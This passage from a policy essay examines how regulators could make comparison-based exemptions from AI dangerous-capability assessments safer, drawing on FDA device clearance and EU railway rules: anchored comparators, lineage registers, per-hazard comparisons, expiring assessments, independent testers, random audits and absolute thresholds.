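Anchoring does not help if the original assessment was wrong or covered the wrong thing. Radiology programs took on new clinical tasks at the first step away from a product that the FDA had examined directly. The original assessment also becomes outdated as outsiders find better ways to use a model. The railway condition that a reference must still qualify today partly addresses this. Before relying on a comparator, the developer could retest it with current tools to check that the original conclusions still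 hold. That would take days if the tests are automated, and would be worth doing even when the new model looks almost identical to the comparator.

### Recording which models depend on which

Anchoring limits drift, but a fault in the comparator can still affect every model accepted because it was similar to that comparator. A regulator could keep a lineage register that lists each new model, its comparator, the dangers the comparison covered and the evidence for the comparison. If testers later found a dangerous ability in the comparator, the regulator could immediately identify the dependent models and suspend their status until someone had examined them.

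The FDA already has much of this information, since manufacturers name their predicates, but when a predicate fails, clearances already based on it normally stand. Under the railway rule, a company that discovers an inadequate safety measure must report it, and the company responsible for the measure must then warn everyone it knows to be using it in other systems. Companies also keep a "hazard record" of how they controlled each danger. The Office of Rail and Road notes that an up-to-date record can help when a system later becomes a reference for another.

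Keeping the register would take little work, but acting on it could take a lot. If 12 models depended on a faulty comparator and testers could complete two full assessments a month, examining all 12 would take six months. A regulator could require temporary safeguards within days, well before the EU Code's six-month deadline, and start with the models that have the most users. For downloadable models, the register could only help people prepare for attacks.

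The register could also discourage developers from looking for faults, because a company that finds a problem in its comparator would have to re-examine every model that depends on it. A regulator could offer more time and lower penalties to companies that report promptly, but it would still need outsiders to test the comparators. The register should also list shared training data and base models, since a weakness can spread through those too.

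### A separate comparison for each danger

A railway reference system covers only the hazards for which the comparison holds. If the new system differs in a way that affects one hazard, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe in that respect or control the hazard another way. Under such a rule, a company could not have used a comparison with a product that assesses breast lesions in place of evidence about how often its own program misses bleeding in the brain, even if both were equally accurate. An AI developer would compare biological, cyber and other dangers separately, and similarity in one field would not exempt a model from scrutiny in another.

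The railway rule lets a company use different references for different hazards, which resembles the split predicates that the FDA forbids. But the company must also show that the whole system works safely as part of the railway. An AI rule could similarly allow one comparator for biology and another for cyberattacks if someone also tests tasks that require both abilities.

More comparisons mean more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs five tests for each of four dangers, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a difference that does not exist. If the errors are independent, an unchanged model will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Lowering the error rate to 0.25% per test cuts the overall rate to about 5%, but detecting a real difference then requires much stronger evidence. A sensible compromise is to repeat any test that sets off an alarm, using more questions, before ordering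 a full assessment.

Separate comparisons also miss any danger that is not on the list. Railway engineers first define a system's purpose and boundaries, but the European Railway Agency still warns that nobody will control a hazard they fail to identify. A general-purpose model has no such boundaries. Part of every quick comparison should therefore be an open-ended search by experts for abilities that the comparator lacks. If they find one, the comparator's assessment should not count for that ability. This would make comparison slower and more expensive.

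### Assessments that expire

A rule can also require a new full assessment after a set period, even if the measured difference is small. This catches changes that the tests missed, including better ways of using an old model. It takes more work than a margin alone because some of the assessments will find nothing new. Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals also suggests that a short deadline can reduce the quality of the assessments.

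An expiry date does not adjust for how fast models are improving, so it works best together with a numerical margin. A full assessment would then be due whenever a model reached either limit, as in Anthropic's old rule.

Railway practice suggests a more precise kind of expiry. Companies record the assumptions that limit their risk assessment, and the European Railway Agency tells them in its guide to update or replace the assessment if those assumptions change. An AI developer could record which tools testers gave the model, how much computing power it used on each task, which safeguards were on and who would have access. If a programmer then published software that made the model far better at long tasks, the assessment would lapse early. Someone would have to watch for such changes, which would be hard with a downloadable model because thousands of people can modify it without telling its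 developer.

### Who chooses the comparator and runs the tests?

The simplest way to stop developers from choosing a favourable comparator is to name the comparator in the rule, for example the developer's most recent fully assessed model. An independent tester could then run the same tests on the new model and the comparator under the same conditions.

The railway rule requires an independent assessor, but only after the company has decided that a change is significant. The company must consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor and reverse the change, and whether recent small changes are significant when taken together. These are good criteria, and a release of model weights would be hard to monitor and reverse. But the company applies them by "expert judgement", and the Office of Rail and Road states that the assessor cannot question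 the result. The safety authority may check how the company reached it.

*Report on the Return of Experience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), a review for the EU's rail agency, says that companies judged fewer than 5% of changes to be significant. This does not prove that companies were avoiding the full process, because most changes to a railway may well be minor. The figure is also approximate, since only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied. But Jovicic found that a shortage of risk experts could only encourage companies to keep calling changes non-significant. An AI developer with too few testers would have the same incentive. Outsiders should therefore check whether the trigger applies, as well as carry out the assessment that follows.

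Anthropic's current policy requires outside review later than that. Apart from reviews requested by its oversight trust, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. These are sensible standards of independence, and a regulator could apply them to the quick comparison too.

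Independent testing requires secure access to unreleased models and may delay launches. A quick comparison takes only days, so repeating it should be feasible, but there may not be enough qualified testers. Jovicic found that railway risk experts were scarce years after the rule took effect, and experts in testing dangerous AI abilities are probably scarcer. Railway companies also normally appoint their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason to keep their clients happy. A regulator could avoid this by assigning testers from an approved list and charging developers a common fee, but a small pool of testers would still limit how many releases could be checked.

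### A lottery for excused models

None of these measures shows how often the trigger misses a model that needed a full assessment. In the railway case, if companies excuse 95% of changes and nobody re-examines a random sample, nobody can tell whether they excused the right ones. Device recalls reveal only some of the cases that were wrongly excused.

A regulator could randomly select some models that were excused from full assessment and fully assess them anyway. It should select them only after the developer has submitted its comparisons, so that the developer can't prepare those models more carefully than the others. A miss would be a model whose full assessment found a material increase in danger that the quick comparison had not.

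| Excused models given a full assessment | Chance of finding at least one miss if the true rate is 10% | Highest plausible miss rate if there are no misses (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 5% |

Five clean results would be only mildly reassuring, and a regulator that could do five of these assessments a year would need six years to reach 30. By then the models, the tests and perhaps the trigger itself would have changed. The lottery is therefore better for exposing a trigger that often fails than for proving that one rarely does. It may also never detect the single miss that leads to a catastrophe.

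It would still discourage carelessness. If the regulator drew one in five excused models, a developer that wrongly excused five releases would have a 67% chance of having at least one selected. Hosted models could be assessed after release, but downloadable ones would have to go through the draw and any assessment before publication, so a developer whose model was drawn might wait a month while its competitors went ahead. Developers could reasonably call this unfair, and a regulator could reduce the burden by paying for the assessment.

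### A fixed level as a backstop

Even an anchored trigger can miss a small increase in capability that makes a model dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, and the trigger's margin is five points. If the comparator scores 78 and a new model scores 81, the three-point difference is too small to activate the trigger. An absolute threshold of 70 would have required a full assessment of both models. Google's alert thresholds already work roughly this way.

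The railway rule also addresses combined risk, which device clearance does not. Engineers can set aside a hazard if its risk is so small that extra safety measures would be unreasonable, but they must also consider whether the combined risk of all such hazards stays below a defined share of the total risk. An AI regulator could likewise limit the combined risk from excused models across the industry.

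Both kinds of limit require an estimate of absolute danger, which developers may be unable to make with confidence. But a backstop does not need to be exact, so it can be set well below the suspected danger level, although this will lead to some unnecessary assessments. If the estimate is too uncertain even for that, the regulator has little basis for deciding that any margin is safe, and should not exempt any model from assessment by comparing it with another.

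### How the existing rules compare

The table covers each rule as written. "Developers" means the current rules of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Feature | 510(k) | EU Code | Developers | Railway rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored comparator | No | Probably, except for models on sale before July 2025 | Google yes; Anthropic and OpenAI partly | Yes, when adding up changes |
| Lineage records and loss of status | Partly; predicates are on record, but clearances normally stand | Yes, with six months to respond | Partly; companies revisit their reports, but have no shared register | Partly; companies must warn others about faulty safety measures |
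| Separate comparison for each danger | No; reviewers compare the overall use and the technology | Yes | Partly; the triggers mostly concern general capability | Yes |
| Expiry date | No | No, if a model is similarly safe for every risk | Anthropic reports every three to six months; OpenAI reviews every six; Google relies on new training runs | No fixed date; changed assumptions require an update |
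| Independent testing | Partly; the FDA reviews the manufacturer's data | No, for risks where a model is similarly safe | Not required for the comparison itself | Partly; an assessor checks significant changes only |
| Random full assessments | No | No, though the Commission can test any model | No | No |
| Absolute backstop | Partly; high-risk types need premarket approval | Partly; no fixed capability level ends the exemption | Yes, though each company sets its own | Partly; companies can use fixed failure rates instead of comparison |

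Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the features are not equally important. The EU Code does well on anchoring and on what happens when a reference model fails, but it removes outside testing for the models that rely on comparison. The developers' rules have the best backstops, but the same company sets the level, runs the tests and interprets the results. The FDA has an outside reviewer when the decision is made, and AI rules would gain more from copying that than from copying the predicate system.

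### The case for absolute thresholds alone

A critic could reasonably ask why anyone should build such a complicated relative trigger instead of using an absolute threshold. An absolute threshold requires no comparator and no chain of comparisons, so drift and inherited clearances cannot arise. Every developer faces the same level, and a company can't make a model look safer by pointing to an earlier one.

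A threshold based on computing power is also easy to enforce. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that regulators can measure and verify training computation. Regulators can also set different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, generally required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

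Lawmakers can also make a threshold easier to update by letting an agency change it without a new law. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. An agency may not use such a power, as the EU's unchanged figure shows. Still, persuading an agency to revise one number may be easier than running a register, a lottery and a pool of independent testers.

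The argument gets stronger as models become more dangerous. OpenAI has already rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. If every new flagship model is above a dangerous level, all of them need a full assessment, and comparison saves no work on the models that matter most. It would mainly exempt weaker models from full assessment. Mistakes with those models would do less harm, but the work saved is also less valuable.

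Absolute thresholds don't settle when to reassess a model. If a developer updates a dangerous model every month and each full assessment takes a month, it will never stop assessing that model. Unless it releases fewer updates, it needs some form of comparison to identify the ones that matter. A computing threshold can't identify them, because a small amount of extra training may change a model's behaviour considerably. A capability threshold can't do so alone either, because someone still has to decide when to measure the capability.

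Fixed levels also cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. Comparing models across a broad range of tests can reveal a sudden jump in an ability for which nobody has set a level. This is a good reason to use relative triggers to prompt a full assessment, but it doesn't justify using them to skip one. If a model is near a dangerous level, or the developer plans to publish its weights, a full assessment is worth its cost even when the comparison shows no difference.
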